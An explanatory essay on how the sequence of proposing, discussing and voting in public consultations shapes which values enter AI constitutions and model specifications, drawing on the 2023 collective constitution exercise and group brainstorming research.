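# How the order of proposing, discussing and voting affects which values the public writes into AI rules

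## The stages of a public process for writing AI rules

In a public process for writing AI rules, members of the public and a developer's staff both help decide how an AI system should behave. The central activity is value elicitation, which means using a set procedure to find out what people want the system to do or avoid. Several organisations have run such processes since 2023. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gathered principles from about a thousand American adults, as Huang, Liao and colleagues describe in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024). OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had a similar number of people in 19 countries judge model answers for its *Collective alignment* project (2025). Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs consulted the public on generative AI in one of the pilots of *Alignment Assemblies*, the Collective Intelligence Project's programme for gathering public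 input on AI.

Each organiser had to choose an order for proposing, discussing and voting. People can propose rules before seeing anyone else's or after voting on a list, and they can discuss before the vote, after it, or not at all. Grossi (2026), in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, treats "who says what when" as the core of governing a large online deliberation, and compares the software that determines this to a parliament's rules of order. It is difficult to establish whether the order also changes the final rules.

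### Why developers and governments ask

The usual reason for asking the public is that a small number of developers set most of the values in AI models and the public has little chance to weigh in, as Anthropic put it in a brief also titled *Collective Constitutional AI*. OpenAI adds that a model's defaults are powerful even where users can personalise it. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI argues that the public's input is still needed as models become more capable, because intelligence alone does not determine which trade-offs a model should make between values.

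*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) draws on older arguments for democracy: public decisions can make the use of power legitimate, they treat people as moral equals, and they bring in knowledge that a small group lacks. It also argues that consulting the public costs companies less than late compliance with regulation, a forced reorganisation or a loss of public trust, but this position paper relies on reasoning and does not measure those costs. The AI & Democracy Foundation, which supports such processes, limits the case to questions of value in its *Frequently asked questions*. A public panel is suited to deciding how to share benefits and burdens, while predicting the effects of an intervention is mostly a matter for experts, though the two kinds of question can rarely be fully separated. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, objects that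 a handful of executives and officials make these decisions in private meetings, and cites a poll in which 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards even if development slowed as a result.

None of these reasons favours one sequence over another. Ovadya and colleagues adopt a definition under which a process is democratic if participants are in some way equal "at an essential stage" of the decision, but the definition doesn't specify which stage is essential. Organisers can give everyone an equal vote and still choose the options or the final wording themselves.

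### What the public's answers turn into

The result may be a constitution, which here means a written list of principles that a developer uses to train or guide a model. Joe Carlsmith, who helped to write Claude's, defines it more loosely as a description of the values and behaviour that its writers intend for an AI system. In *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions*, Carlsmith (2026) regards creating and grading training data as a more important use than instructing the model directly. Anthropic has changed the format since its public exercise. Its earlier constitution consisted of standalone principles, whereas the document announced in *Claude's new constitution* (2026) explains at length why Claude should behave in certain ways. The public can vote yes or no on a standalone principle more easily than on a connected explanation, which would probably need more discussion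 and drafting before a ballot made sense.

A specification serves a similar purpose. OpenAI's Model Spec contains hard rules, which users and developers cannot override, and defaults, which they can. The company reorganised it around five values in October 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change, and a group from across the company approves the final text. In its 2025 exercise, OpenAI warned that the higher a rule stood in the spec's hierarchy, the less likely the company was to adopt public suggestions about it.

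Policy advice is the loosest form. One of the Collective Intelligence Project's 2023 pilots, with OpenAI, produced a ranked list of the AI risks that most concern the American public, and the Taiwanese pilot was meant to inform government policy. Governments had already sought public advice on other subjects. *AI-Voyager* (2026) lists public input to Finland's off-road traffic law and to proposed federal rules in the United States.

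These documents also differ in how binding they are. Ovadya and colleagues describe a scale that begins with an authority deciding alone. At the next level, the public's output informs the authority, which interprets it as it likes. One level higher, the public produces rules ready for use, and the authority adopts them unless it amends or vetoes them by a procedure or criteria fixed beforehand. Above that, the public's output is binding. Low on the scale, there is nearly always one more stage after the public finishes, in which staff select and reword its output.

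### Four letters for the stages

Grossi describes online deliberation as a loop in which the platform collects ideas and people's attitudes to them, then shows the group a summary, which prompts new ideas. The option set is whatever participants can vote on at a given moment. Participants add options during a divergent stage by proposing rules, reasons or wordings. A convergent stage removes or ranks options by filtering, merging, voting or choosing.

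Four letters can describe most processes: P for proposing, D for discussing, W for drafting the wording, and V for voting or ranking. Proposing is divergent, meaning that it adds possible rules, while voting is convergent because it narrows them down. Discussion can do both, since it may bring up a rule nobody had thought of or persuade a group to drop one. Drafting can also do both. For example, an editor who merges two proposals into a compromise shortens the list but also adds a new sentence to it.

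| Order | What participants do | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| P-V | Write rules, then vote on the collected list | An open call for suggestions followed by a ballot |
| V-P | Vote on an existing list, then add rules of their own | The 2023 collective constitution, which required 30 votes first |
| P-D-V | Write rules, discuss them, then vote | The nominal group technique, a meeting format of silent writing, sharing, clarification and private ranking |
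| V-D-V | Vote, discuss, then vote again on the same questions | The deliberative poll, in which a random sample answers a survey before and after briefing and discussion |

V-P and V-D-V both start with a proposing stage that their labels leave out. In V-P, people need a list to vote on, so in practice the organisers write the first entries and participants add to them. In V-D-V, whoever wrote the survey questions did the proposing.

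The letters don't show who carries out each stage, which matters a good deal for W. *Can AI agents make law?* (2026) describes an experiment that follows the order P-D-W-V with AI agents in place of people. Each agent writes three or four articles alone, reacts to the anonymised pool of articles and gives a final argument. Another agent, the Secretary, then drafts a constitution, and the debating agents vote on every sub-point. The Secretary sees the reactions and final arguments but not the original articles, so a sentence from an article reaches the ballot only if some of it came up in the discussion.

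OpenAI's 2025 exercise was closer to V-P-W. Participants ranked four candidate answers to a prompt, explained their choices and wrote their own grading criteria. A researcher and a reasoning model, working separately, then turned this material into proposed rules. Nobody took the proposed rules back to the participants, which OpenAI lists as a limitation because its interpretation may not match what they meant.

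Editing the proposed rules before the vote instead of after it can reverse the result. Suppose 100 people each choose one rule. "The AI should give its own opinion when asked" gets 35 votes, "The AI should share its view if the user wants it" gets 25, and "The AI should never give opinions" gets 40, so the ban comes first. If an editor merges the two near-identical rules before the vote, and all their supporters accept the merged text, it beats the ban by 60 to 40.

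### Order inside a stage

Each stage also has an internal order, such as the order of items on a screen or speakers around a table, which an organiser can change without changing the sequence of stages. Grossi distinguishes two ways of showing ideas to voters. A platform can show everyone the same ranking, as LiquidFeedback does, or show different ideas to different people, as Polis does (the voting tool behind the 2023 collective constitution). Both work with either P-V or V-P. If a rule near the bottom of a long common list does badly, the cause may be its position rather than the fact that proposing came before voting.

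On a platform that stays open for days, each person may vote before proposing (V-P) while the group as a whole alternates between voting and proposing. Early participants vote mostly on the organisers' examples, while later ones see a much longer list with many ideas from other participants.

### What it means for a value to win

The invented rule "The AI should give its own opinion when asked" can win in three senses. It can enter the final list, rank first, or appear in the finished document as a participant wrote it.

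A change in the ranking, selection or wording of rules need not change the other two. If the final list has room for 20 rules, and a new sequence moves the opinion rule from first place to fifteenth, the list still contains the same rules. Similarly, if an editor changes the opinion rule to "The AI may share a view after setting out the main alternatives", it may still rank first despite being very different from what its author proposed, while the rule in twentieth place may keep its original wording.

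Which sense matters most depends on how the document is used. In a ranked list of risks, rank matters most. If a developer trains a model on a list and gives every principle equal weight, a principle has to get onto the list, but its rank makes no difference. Huang and colleagues mention the alternative of weighting principles during training by how much support they received, which would let rank affect the model's behaviour too. Wording matters whenever a person or a model has to interpret the text. OpenAI gives the example of a rule that the model should generally fulfil requests from any point on the opinion spectrum. Readers could apply this rule in different ways and so rank the same answers differently.

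### Three ways order can act

The order of proposing and voting can change which rules people get to vote on. For example, a participant who writes a proposal before seeing any others might suggest that the AI should give its own opinion when asked. If the same participant first votes on thirty statements about safety, they might propose another safety rule instead, and the opinion rule would never be put to a vote.

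The order of the stages can change what people prefer. A participant who would vote for the opinion rule on first reading might vote against it after an hour's discussion of what happens when one system gives the same political opinion to millions of people.

The timing of a proposal can also change the recorded vote without changing anyone's preferences. If 60% of participants would agree with the opinion rule whenever they were asked, it would get about 60% support if someone proposed it on the first day. But if someone proposed it in the last hour, only four people might vote, and the rule would be dropped if three of them happened to be against it.

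An organiser who suspects that options are missing can collect proposals earlier, or from people who have seen no list. More votes or a better estimate can correct a faulty record without anybody reconsidering their views. A change of preference is harder to remedy, because somebody has to judge whether the change was for the better. The final tally could look the same whether discussion gave people information they lacked or they followed the first confident speaker. Following the first speaker is an instance of anchoring, in which what people see or hear first influences their later judgements.

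A single change in the order of stages can have several effects at once. In the 100-person example, the editor's merger changed the options and also stopped two groups with nearly the same preference from splitting their votes.

### Why the evidence is hard to read

The direct way to test how the order of stages affects the results is to repeat the same exercise with the stages in a different order. Most AI exercises were run only once, in one order. Anthropic's participants were American adults who already had some familiarity with generative AI, and they agreed or disagreed with short general principles. OpenAI's participants came from many countries, could read English, and ranked answers to specific prompts. If the two groups favored different values, the difference could be due to the sample, the topic or the voting method as well as the order of stages.

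Huang and colleagues chart their main design decisions and treat them as settings that anyone designing a new process would have to choose afresh. *Living constitutions* (2026) argues that whoever designs a participatory procedure makes value-laden choices before anyone takes part, and may have no democratic authority to make them. The process that would confer that authority cannot exist until somebody has designed it. So an organiser has no neutral sequence to use as a baseline, and can only compare one sequence with another.

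Random assignment would isolate the effect of the order. The organiser would draw participants from one pool, keep the topic and the voting rule fixed, and randomly assign who proposes first and who votes first. Researchers have run experiments of this kind on groups and surveys, but mostly on subjects other than AI, so applying their results to AI rules is an inference.

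## Collecting proposals before anyone ranks them

An organiser who wants rules in the public's own words has reason to ask for proposals before showing anyone a ballot. The organiser can have people write alone or think aloud together, and can invite criticism straight away or only once the list is complete. Researchers have compared these arrangements since the 1950s, usually by asking students to propose products, course improvements or remedies for public problems.

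### The nominal group technique

The nominal group technique is the best-known meeting format for the order P-D-V. According to SSWM, an online toolbox for water and sanitation projects, Andre Delbecq and Andrew Van de Ven developed it in 1968 to let people take part in social planning, and groups usually have 9 to 12 people. *Nominal Group Technique* (Dunham, 1998) divides the meeting into four steps.

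In the nominal group technique, members begin by writing down their ideas in silence, which keeps the first or loudest speaker from deciding what everyone else thinks about. The technique is called "nominal" because members are a group in name only at this stage.

The facilitator then goes round the table, and each member reads out one idea per turn for a flip chart. Taking turns prevents a talkative member from filling the chart while a shy one contributes nothing.

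Discussion starts only when the chart is complete, and the group takes the ideas one by one. This stops the group from spending the whole hour on the most contentious proposal. In the version that University of Wisconsin Extension (2017) teaches, whoever suggested an idea can explain it, which should keep people from voting on a rule they have misread.

Finally, members rate the ideas privately, and their combined ratings decide the order. A private ballot spares people from defending an unpopular choice, but it can't undo the effect of the earlier discussion. Burton (1987), in *The Acute Susceptibility of Nominal Grouping to Negativity*, found that even slight negativity could significantly sway the final vote. In a session on AI rules, a rule might lose its place because of one sceptical remark during the explanations, even though the votes are private.

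University of Wisconsin Extension recommends the technique when some members may not speak up and when the subject is controversial. Both conditions are likely with AI rules. The closing vote is optional in its guide, so an organiser could run the first three steps with several small groups, pool their charts and put the result to a much larger group of people.

In *The effectiveness of Nominal, Delphi, and Interacting group decision making processes*, Van de Ven and Delbecq (1974) compared their nominal group technique with ordinary group discussion and with the Delphi technique, in which members never meet but answer a questionnaire, see a summary of the group's answers and then answer again. The task was to write a job description for dormitory counsellors. They concluded that nominal groups generate information more effectively than ordinary discussion groups, and nominal group members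 were also more satisfied than Delphi members. The task is unusually close to writing rules for AI, since a job description also lists what somebody in a role should do. But Van de Ven and Delbecq were testing their own method, and they compared whole procedures, so the advantage could come from the silent writing, the turn-taking or the private vote.

### Why talking groups lose ideas

Research on brainstorming looks only at the part of a meeting in which people produce ideas. Alex Osborn, who popularised brainstorming, claimed in 1957 that the average person could think up twice as many ideas in a group as alone. Taylor, Berry and Block tested this in 1958 by giving people 12 minutes to produce ideas, either alone or in groups of four. They then pooled the lists of four people who had worked alone and removed duplicates. The pooled lists contained nearly twice as many different ideas as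 the groups' lists. (Psychologists also call these pools "nominal groups", although the people in them never meet.) Diehl and Stroebe (1987), in *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups*, counted 22 such experiments. People working alone did better in 18 of them, and the four ties all involved groups of two.

People in a group discussion have to wait their turn to speak. They may also fear what others will think of their ideas, or leave the effort to others because nobody tracks who contributed what. Diehl and Stroebe ran four experiments to test how much each of these mattered.

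To test whether people were leaving the work to others, the researchers gave 48 schoolboys 15 minutes to suggest how relations between Germans and foreign "guest workers" could improve. Some boys expected their individual output to be compared with someone else's, while others expected only a group total to count. Personal accountability raised the average from about 24 ideas to 32 when the boys talked in groups, and from 65 to 84 when they worked alone and their lists were pooled. So effort mattered, but even the accountable talking groups produced about half as many ideas as the unaccountable boys who worked alone. Whether the boys worked alone or together explained 83% of the variation in output, and accountability explained 8%.

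Fear of judgement also reduced the number of ideas. In the next experiment, 36 psychology students all worked alone. Asked how to increase economic growth, students with no audience averaged about 46 ideas, compared with 29 among those who believed that judges were listening behind a one-way mirror and 24 among those who expected other students to watch a recording in class. Diehl and Stroebe had predicted a larger loss on controversial topics but did not find one. However, they counted a topic as controversial if students had to argue for something that they and their peers opposed, such as reducing the number of guest workers. The experiment therefore does not show whether someone who sincerely holds an unpopular view would withhold it from a consultation on AI.

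Diehl and Stroebe then varied both accountability and fear of judgement in an experiment with 64 students. The gap between groups that talked and individuals whose ideas were pooled remained, and it still explained more than 70% of the variation, so neither factor could be the main cause.

The remaining possible explanation was that people had to wait while others spoke. For the last experiment, the researchers put students in separate rooms with microphones and a panel of lights that showed when another member of their group of four was speaking. Some students had to keep quiet while anyone else's light was on, and others could ignore the lights. The topic was how to reduce unemployment in Germany.

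| Condition | Average number of different ideas per four people |
|---|---|
| Talking together in one room | 55.7 |
| Separate rooms, waiting for a turn, hearing the others | 37.7 |
| Separate rooms, waiting for a turn, hearing nothing | 45.7 |
| Separate rooms, speaking at any time | 102.7 |
| Working alone, without the waiting rule | 106.0 |

Having to wait cut output by half or more, even when the students couldn't hear each other. A shortage of speaking time doesn't explain this, because talk filled only 73% of the session in the ordinary groups. Diehl and Stroebe suspected that people can hold only a few ideas in mind while they wait, and so stop developing new ones. In *Production blocking and idea generation*, Nijstad, Stroebe and Lodewijkx followed this up by simulating the delays for individuals at computer terminals. In *Beyond Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups*, Stroebe,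 Nijstad and Rietzschel conclude from three decades of research that waiting to speak interferes with thinking. Each condition in the 1987 experiment had only three groups, so the figures are rough, but the differences are large and fit the earlier results.

Waiting is a problem in meetings but not on a website, where thousands of people can type at the same time. An online organiser therefore avoids the largest known loss whether people propose before or after they vote. The case for proposing first online has to rest on something else, most plausibly on what people see before they write.

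*From Quantity to Quality* (Rietzschel, 2005) describes a 2002 experiment in which Nijstad, Stroebe and Lodewijkx showed people example ideas while they brainstormed. People who saw examples from a few categories came up with as many ideas as people who saw examples from many, but their ideas covered fewer categories. A count of proposals would have missed the difference. People who read a list of safety rules before writing their own could also end up proposing rules from fewer categories. This is a reason to choose seed statements carefully, since they are the first examples participants see.

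### Working alone first, then together

Diehl and Stroebe suggested that people should develop ideas alone and use the group to evaluate them. Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich (2010), in *Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea*, compared a version of this with ordinary teamwork. They asked 44 students on a product design course to work in groups of four and think of new products that students might buy. Each group tried both methods. In one, members worked together for 30 minutes. In the other, they worked alone for 10 minutes, ranked their own ideas, and then spent 20 minutes together sharing them and thinking of more. After each method, the group had five more minutes to agree on its best five ideas. A panel of 41 business students rated the ideas' commercial value, and 88 college students rated how likely they would be to buy the products.

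Collecting more ideas should produce a better best idea, even if the average idea is no better. Suppose that the quality of each idea is an independent random draw, and let F(x) be the probability that a single idea scores x or less. The probability that all n ideas score x or less is F(x)ⁿ, which shrinks as n grows, so at least one high-scoring idea becomes more likely. For example, if one idea in twenty is excellent, a list of 12 contains an excellent idea 46% of the time and a list of 28 does so 76% of the time, though the group still has to recognise it.

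| Measure (ratings from 1 to 10) | Alone, then together | Together throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas per group in 30 minutes | 28.5 | 11.8 |
| All ideas: commercial value | 4.79 | 4.52 |
| All ideas: likelihood of buying | 4.93 | 4.58 |
| Best five produced: commercial value | 6.03 | 5.18 |
| Best five produced: likelihood of buying | 6.20 | 5.30 |
| Five the group chose: commercial value | 4.63 | 4.77 |
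| Five the group chose: likelihood of buying | 4.95 | 4.63 |

Groups whose members started alone produced more than twice as many ideas, and their best five were clearly better. Most of that advantage disappeared when the groups picked five ideas themselves. Their picks scored about as well as their average idea, and the two methods no longer differed significantly on commercial value. The correlation between a group's own ranking and the raters' was below 0.2 for groups that had started alone, and not significantly different from zero for the others. Rankings that people made privately, before talking to anyone, matched the raters' judgements better than either kind of group ranking did. This supports private ballots, though the nominal group technique holds its ballot after the discussion.

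Girotra and colleagues also tested the common claim that people in a team improve on one another's ideas. Coders compared each idea with the one before it. Consecutive ideas were more alike when people had worked together throughout, so the teams were building on earlier suggestions. But the ideas that built on earlier ones were no better than the rest.

The result on the quality of the best ideas is less certain than the result on the number of ideas. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Where the Best and Worst Ideas Come From* covers an earlier report by the same three researchers that found the opposite. Given equal time, ordinary teams produced significantly better top ideas than groups whose members started alone. The published experiment also drew all its participants from a single course.

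### Longer lists and better choices

Rietzschel, Nijstad and Stroebe (2006), in *Productivity is not enough*, tested whether people who produce more ideas also choose better ones. Rietzschel's earlier dissertation describes how students at the University of Amsterdam suggested improvements to the teaching in their psychology department, either alone or in talking groups of three, and then picked the four best ideas. Three students working alone produced 57 different ideas between them, while a talking group produced 27. The students working alone also produced more ideas that a rater scored above average for both originality and feasibility (13 against 4).

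The ideas they chose were no better. Under both arrangements, the students chose about as well as if they had drawn ideas from their list at random, and groups with more good ideas on the list didn't choose better ones. But the design made it hard for the solitary workers to benefit from their longer lists, because each chose only from their own ideas, whereas everyone in the nominal group technique votes on the whole chart. Rietzschel describes two other experiments, with conflicting results, in which people pooled their ideas before choosing together. Putman and Paulus (2003) found that groups whose members had first worked alone chose more original ideas, while Faure (2004) found no difference.

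To test whether the Amsterdam students hadn't known what to look for, Rietzschel gave each of 30 students a list of ideas from the first experiment and told half of them to choose by originality and feasibility. Their choices were no more original or feasible than those of the other half. But students in both halves reported choosing ideas they wanted to see put into practice, with an average of 4.3 on a five-point scale. This was poor selection by the researchers' measure, but the purpose of a public vote on values would be for people to choose what they want put into practice.

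In *Beyond Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups*, Stroebe, Nijstad and Rietzschel report that people tend to prefer feasible ideas to original ones. If voters judge proposed AI rules the same way, an unfamiliar proposal could reach the list and still do badly because voters can't picture how it would work. Its author would then benefit from a chance to explain it, which the nominal group technique provides and an online ballot alone doesn't.

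### Judging ideas while producing them

Osborn's rules for brainstorming forbid criticism while people are producing ideas. Rietzschel and colleagues tested a weak form of this advice in the Amsterdam experiment. Half the groups received proposing and choosing as two separate tasks, with 30 minutes for each, and the other half received both instructions at once, with an hour to divide as they liked. Students who worked alone produced more ideas under the combined instructions (68 per three students, against 46), partly because they kept going for longer. Groups that talked produced ideas more slowly under the combined instructions (0.8 a minute, against 1.3), but they also took longer and ended with about the same number. On the video recordings, every group with the combined task finished proposing before it started to choose. So nobody criticised ideas as they arose, and the experiment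 measured only the effect of knowing that a choice was coming.

In *Collective Engagement in Creative Tasks*, Harvey and Kou (2013) observed four American healthcare policy groups that mixed proposing ideas with evaluating them as they prepared recommendations for a federal agency. Two of the groups began by evaluating a small set of ideas, and Harvey and Kou found that this did not impede their creativity. Writing for Social Science Space, they argue that evaluation can help a group turn its members' separate ideas into a collective product.

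With four groups and no random assignment, there is no way to know whether the two that evaluated early would have done better had they waited. But their task resembles writing a constitution more than inventing products for students does. A set of policies has to be consistent, and criticism can reveal conflicts while there is still time to fix them. If one participant proposes that the AI should give its own opinion when asked and another proposes that it should never give opinions, collecting more proposals on other subjects doesn't help. Somebody has to notice the conflict and perhaps suggest an exception. An organiser could get some of both benefits by collecting written proposals first and then asking small groups to criticise and rework them.

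### From ideas to rules

The finding most likely to hold for AI rules is that people who write alone first put more options on the list. Diehl and Stroebe's students were discussing guest workers and unemployment, so the finding isn't limited to consumer products. It also doesn't depend on scoring quality, because counting different ideas only requires judging whether two of them are the same. The earlier calculation about a list's quality also applies to its range. If one proposal in twenty concerns how an AI should treat people with disabilities, a list of 28 has a 76% chance of including that concern, compared with 46% for a list of 12.

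Having people write proposals alone protects variety only if they also think independently. If many participants ask the same chatbot to help them draft, a thousand entries could contain far fewer than a thousand separate ideas. An organiser worried about this could ask for a first version written without a chatbot.

Even people who write unaided may start with obvious ideas. Rietzschel cites research in which people's ideas became more original as they went on, and in which people produced more ideas when the researchers divided the problem into parts. An organiser could ask each person for several rules, and ask separately about subjects such as political opinions and medical advice. But whoever divides up the topic also decides which subjects the rules address.

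It is much less clear that starting alone would improve the best rule. Girotra and colleagues could compare 443 product ideas because commercial value and willingness to buy are reasonable tests of a product. The nearest equivalent for an AI rule is the share of people who would agree with it, which is a poorer test. "The AI should be helpful" would probably score very highly but give a developer little guidance, while a rule that protects a small minority might deserve a place despite modest support. Originality is an even worse test, since novelty doesn't make a constitution better. The poor selection in these experiments is also weak evidence that the public would choose its rules badly, because the participants may have wanted something other than what the raters were measuring.

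Diehl and Stroebe removed repeated ideas because they were counting distinct ones. But in a public process, if 200 people independently propose the same rule, the repetition is evidence that the rule matters to them. An organiser who merges duplicates should therefore record how many people proposed each rule.

A wider range of proposals also means a longer list. At the rates that Girotra and colleagues measured, a thousand people in groups of four would produce about 7,000 proposals if they started alone and about 3,000 if they worked together throughout. Many would be duplicates, but even with those merged, few participants would read the whole list, and most would vote on only part of it.

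## Voting before proposing: the 2023 collective constitution

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about a thousand Americans to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" Participants had to vote on existing rules before they could write their own, an order of V-P. Making people read part of a list before they add to it can keep the list from becoming too long to read. The organisers trained a model on the result and published their data and many of their judgement calls, so readers can trace individual rules from the first screen to the model's answers.

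### What participants saw

PureSpectrum, a survey company, recruited American adults to match the population by age, gender, income and geography. The organisers accepted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family. In pilots without this filter, people had submitted text that was off topic or made no sense.

Participants used a modified version of Polis, which shows one statement at a time and offers the answers "Agree", "Disagree" and "Pass / Unsure". They could also add statements for others to vote on, which makes Polis a wiki survey. They could not reply to one another.

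The organisers started the list with 21 seed statements. Huang and colleagues found that people in pilots without seeds were often confused and proposed things outside the scope of the exercise. Seven seeds, including "The AI should not be threatening or aggressive", drew on Anthropic's own constitution for Claude. The others added other points of view, such as "The AI should act in support of democracy". The organisers marked eight of the 21 as potentially controversial. The number of seeds was typical of the 119 Polis conversations Gelauff (2026) examined in *It Takes Three to Converse*, where organisers had prepared a median of 23.

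The published figures are slightly inconsistent. Huang and colleagues report 1,002 participants, 38,252 votes and an average of 34 votes each, but those totals give an average of about 38. The news site DailyAI put the number of participants at 1,094, which gives an average of 34.97. The organisers removed invalid participants before their analysis, so the vote total and the average probably come from the raw data, and the figure of 1,002 from the cleaned data.

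### Thirty votes before a proposal

Polis normally lets people add a statement at any time, but the organisers required each participant to vote on 30 statements first, or on all of them if there were fewer. Huang and colleagues say the rule helped reduce duplicates and nonsense. This is plausible, since someone who has read 30 statements knows what a proposal looks like and may find their own idea already there. But Huang and colleagues give no figures for a version without the rule, and even with it, moderators removed three-quarters of submissions. Gelauff found that moderators rejected 45% of submissions in the Polis conversations where participants could vote on a large and growing list.

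A threshold of 30 votes could also keep people from proposing at all. The median participant in Gelauff's data cast 28 votes in a first session, and few people came back for a second, so the same rule would have prevented about half of them from proposing. This evidently didn't happen in 2023, when participants submitted 1,127 statements, an average of more than one each, whereas only 16% of the people in Gelauff's data wrote anything. The 2023 participants were recruited through a survey company and instructed to contribute principles, so they may have seen writing one as part of the job. A website open to volunteers would probably lose many more proposals.

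The other possible drawback is that people propose variations on what they have just read, much as a narrow set of examples narrowed people's ideas in the brainstorming experiment by Nijstad, Stroebe and Lodewijkx. Thirty statements are a lot of examples, and participants read them immediately before writing. We can't tell how large this effect was in the 2023 exercise, because nobody wrote proposals before voting.

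Voting first also makes the number of times people propose a rule a poorer guide to how much it matters to them. Someone who has just clicked "Agree" on a rule has little reason to propose it themselves. The organiser can see how many people accept the rule when shown it, but not how many would have thought of it.

### What the moderators removed

The Collective Intelligence Project did all the moderation, using criteria that it and Anthropic had set beforehand. Its moderators removed duplicates and statements that were hateful, nonsensical, irrelevant or too badly phrased to understand. Where they could, they reworded a statement instead of deleting it, so "Never sexually harass" became "The AI should never sexually harass users." Moderation reduced the 1,127 submissions to 275.

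To remove some statements, the moderators had to judge what counts as a rule for an AI. They dropped "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model could not report anything, and training it on a principle would not change that. But the person who wrote it may have been expressing a view about privacy and the law that many others would have opposed. Because the statement was removed before the count, we don't know how the public would have divided on it.

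Moderation was by far the largest convergent step, removing 852 statements. Judging from the mergers that Huang and colleagues list, roughly 110 of the remaining 275 statements made it into the constitution in some form, so the vote eliminated about 165. Many of the 852 were surely duplicates or gibberish, and deleting those removes no values from the list, but it does remove the evidence of how often people proposed the same thing. In their first account of the project, Huang and colleagues concede that keeping duplicates would in some sense have preserved majority opinion better, and say they were unsure whether they had made the right choice.

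### Agreement in both groups

The organisers ranked the 275 statements by group-aware consensus, a score that Polis calculates. Polis first places people who vote alike close together on a two-dimensional map, then divides the map into opinion groups. In this exercise it found two. For each statement s, the score multiplies the estimated agreement rates of all the groups:

GAC(s) = P(agree | group A, s) × P(agree | group B, s)

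The score runs from 0, when nobody in at least one group agrees, to 1, when everyone in every group does. A "Pass / Unsure" vote does not count as agreement, so confusion about a statement lowers its score just as disagreement does. Statements in the exercise scored between 0.04 and 0.96, with a median of 0.70. The effective cut-off was 0.723.

| Invented statement | Group A agrees | Group B agrees | Score | Result |
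|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The AI should be polite" | 90% | 85% | 0.765 | Passes |
| "The AI should defend free speech" | 95% | 70% | 0.665 | Fails |
| "The AI should be cautious" | 85% | 85% | 0.7225 | Fails narrowly |

The score can reverse the result of an ordinary count. If group A contains 80% of the participants, then 90% of all participants agree with the free speech rule and 89% agree with the politeness rule, so the free speech rule would come first in an ordinary count. It fails under the score because only 70% of the smaller group agreed with it. A rule cannot pass with less than 72.3% agreement in either group, even if everyone in the other group agrees.

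The length of Anthropic's constitution determined the cut-off. Two people independently broke that document and the public's statements into separate ideas, then settled their differences by consensus. Anthropic's text contained 95 ideas, so the organisers took statements from the top of the public's ranking until they also had 95 ideas. They chose this length because they knew their training method worked with a document of about that size, and because it made the two constitutions easier to compare. Both are reasonable motives, but neither concerns how much agreement a public rule should need. A longer document from Anthropic would have let in less popular rules from the public.

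The ranking also depends on how Polis draws the groups. It always forms at least two, and it builds each grouping on the previous one, so the order in which votes arrive can affect the result. When Gelauff recalculated the number of groups from the final votes of 112 conversations, the result matched the reported number in only 70. If Polis had split group B in half, and the politeness rule had 95% support in one half and 75% in the other, the rule's score would have dropped from 0.765 to 0.641. The cut-off would also have dropped, because the organisers would still have wanted 95 ideas, but rules that divide group B would have ranked lower relative to rules that don't.

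### The kinds of value that pass

Rules needed much more than majority support to enter the collective constitution, although *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes it as a kind of majority rule. A rule that 60% of each group supported would have scored 0.36 and failed by a wide margin. The method gives each group something close to a veto, which protects the group from rules it dislikes but does nothing to get its own priorities onto the list.

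Broad and inoffensive rules do well under such a method. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025), which describes work with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, warns that selecting by agreement alone may favour bland or abstract statements over ones concrete enough to use. Parts of the public constitution fit this description, such as its instructions to choose the response that "has the most good qualities", that is "most worthwhile" and that is "most acceptable". Nine of the 13 seeds that the organisers had not marked as controversial made it into the final text. None of the eight marked controversial did, although one principle written by participants touches on conspiracy theories, as one of those seeds had.

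Huang and colleagues take the high agreement as a sign that public participation in AI could transcend partisan divides. But high agreement is normal on Polis. In Gelauff's data, 82% of statements drew more agreement than disagreement, mostly on subjects unrelated to AI. And people who agree that an AI should be "fair and impartial" may still disagree about what a fair answer on abortion or gun control is.

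A more specific public can produce more specific values. *Community Models*, a later open-source project from the Collective Intelligence Project, lets groups write guidelines for their own models. One need that came up there was to put legal counsel ahead of parole officers. A national sample would be unlikely to think of this, and many of its members would probably press "Pass / Unsure" if asked to vote on it.

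An organiser could also select statements differently using the same votes. Ranking statements one at a time can fill a list with rules that all please the same people. *Representation with Incomplete Votes* (2022) tested methods that choose statements as a set, so that each sizeable group of like-minded voters gets some of what it approves of, and found that this matters for some Polis datasets. *Living constitutions* proposes keeping disagreement in the document by giving a contested provision a main wording and one or more minority wordings. It argues that outsiders can't check a text for capture by one interest if it contains only the winning wordings. Either change would help a value that a minority holds strongly, but only if somebody had proposed that value and the moderators had kept it.

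### Merging and rewording after the vote

Three people independently looked for similar statements among the winners, then agreed on how to combine them, reducing 72 statements to 34. Merging couldn't affect which statements won, because people on Polis can agree with as many statements as they like, so similar statements don't split the vote as the two similar rules did in the earlier example. But some of the merged sentences combine ideas that participants had voted on separately. One principle is to choose the response that does most to encourage the common good, inspire "robust peaceful dialogue" and help communities flourish. It combines three statements, and participants didn't vote on the combined version.

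The organisers merged similar statements partly to avoid giving an idea extra weight just because several people had phrased it differently, but they didn't fully succeed. Three statements about disability became one principle, whereas 13 about honesty and reliability became eight, including separate principles on telling the truth, not lying and not spreading misinformation. The organisers didn't weight principles by support, so honesty took up more of the constitution than disability because of how finely they had divided it.

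The last step was to turn each statement into an instruction for training. Anthropic's method, Constitutional AI, has a model compare two answers to a prompt and pick the one that better fits a principle. "AI should be respectful" therefore became "Choose the response that is most respectful". The organisers tried to change as little as possible, but the new wording ranks answers instead of setting a standard for them to meet. A participant who agrees that an AI should be respectful may think most polite answers are respectful enough, while the instruction always favours the more respectful of the two. Huang and colleagues considered a template that would have quoted each public statement unaltered, but decided against it because it departed from the style they knew worked in training.

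### The two constitutions and the two models

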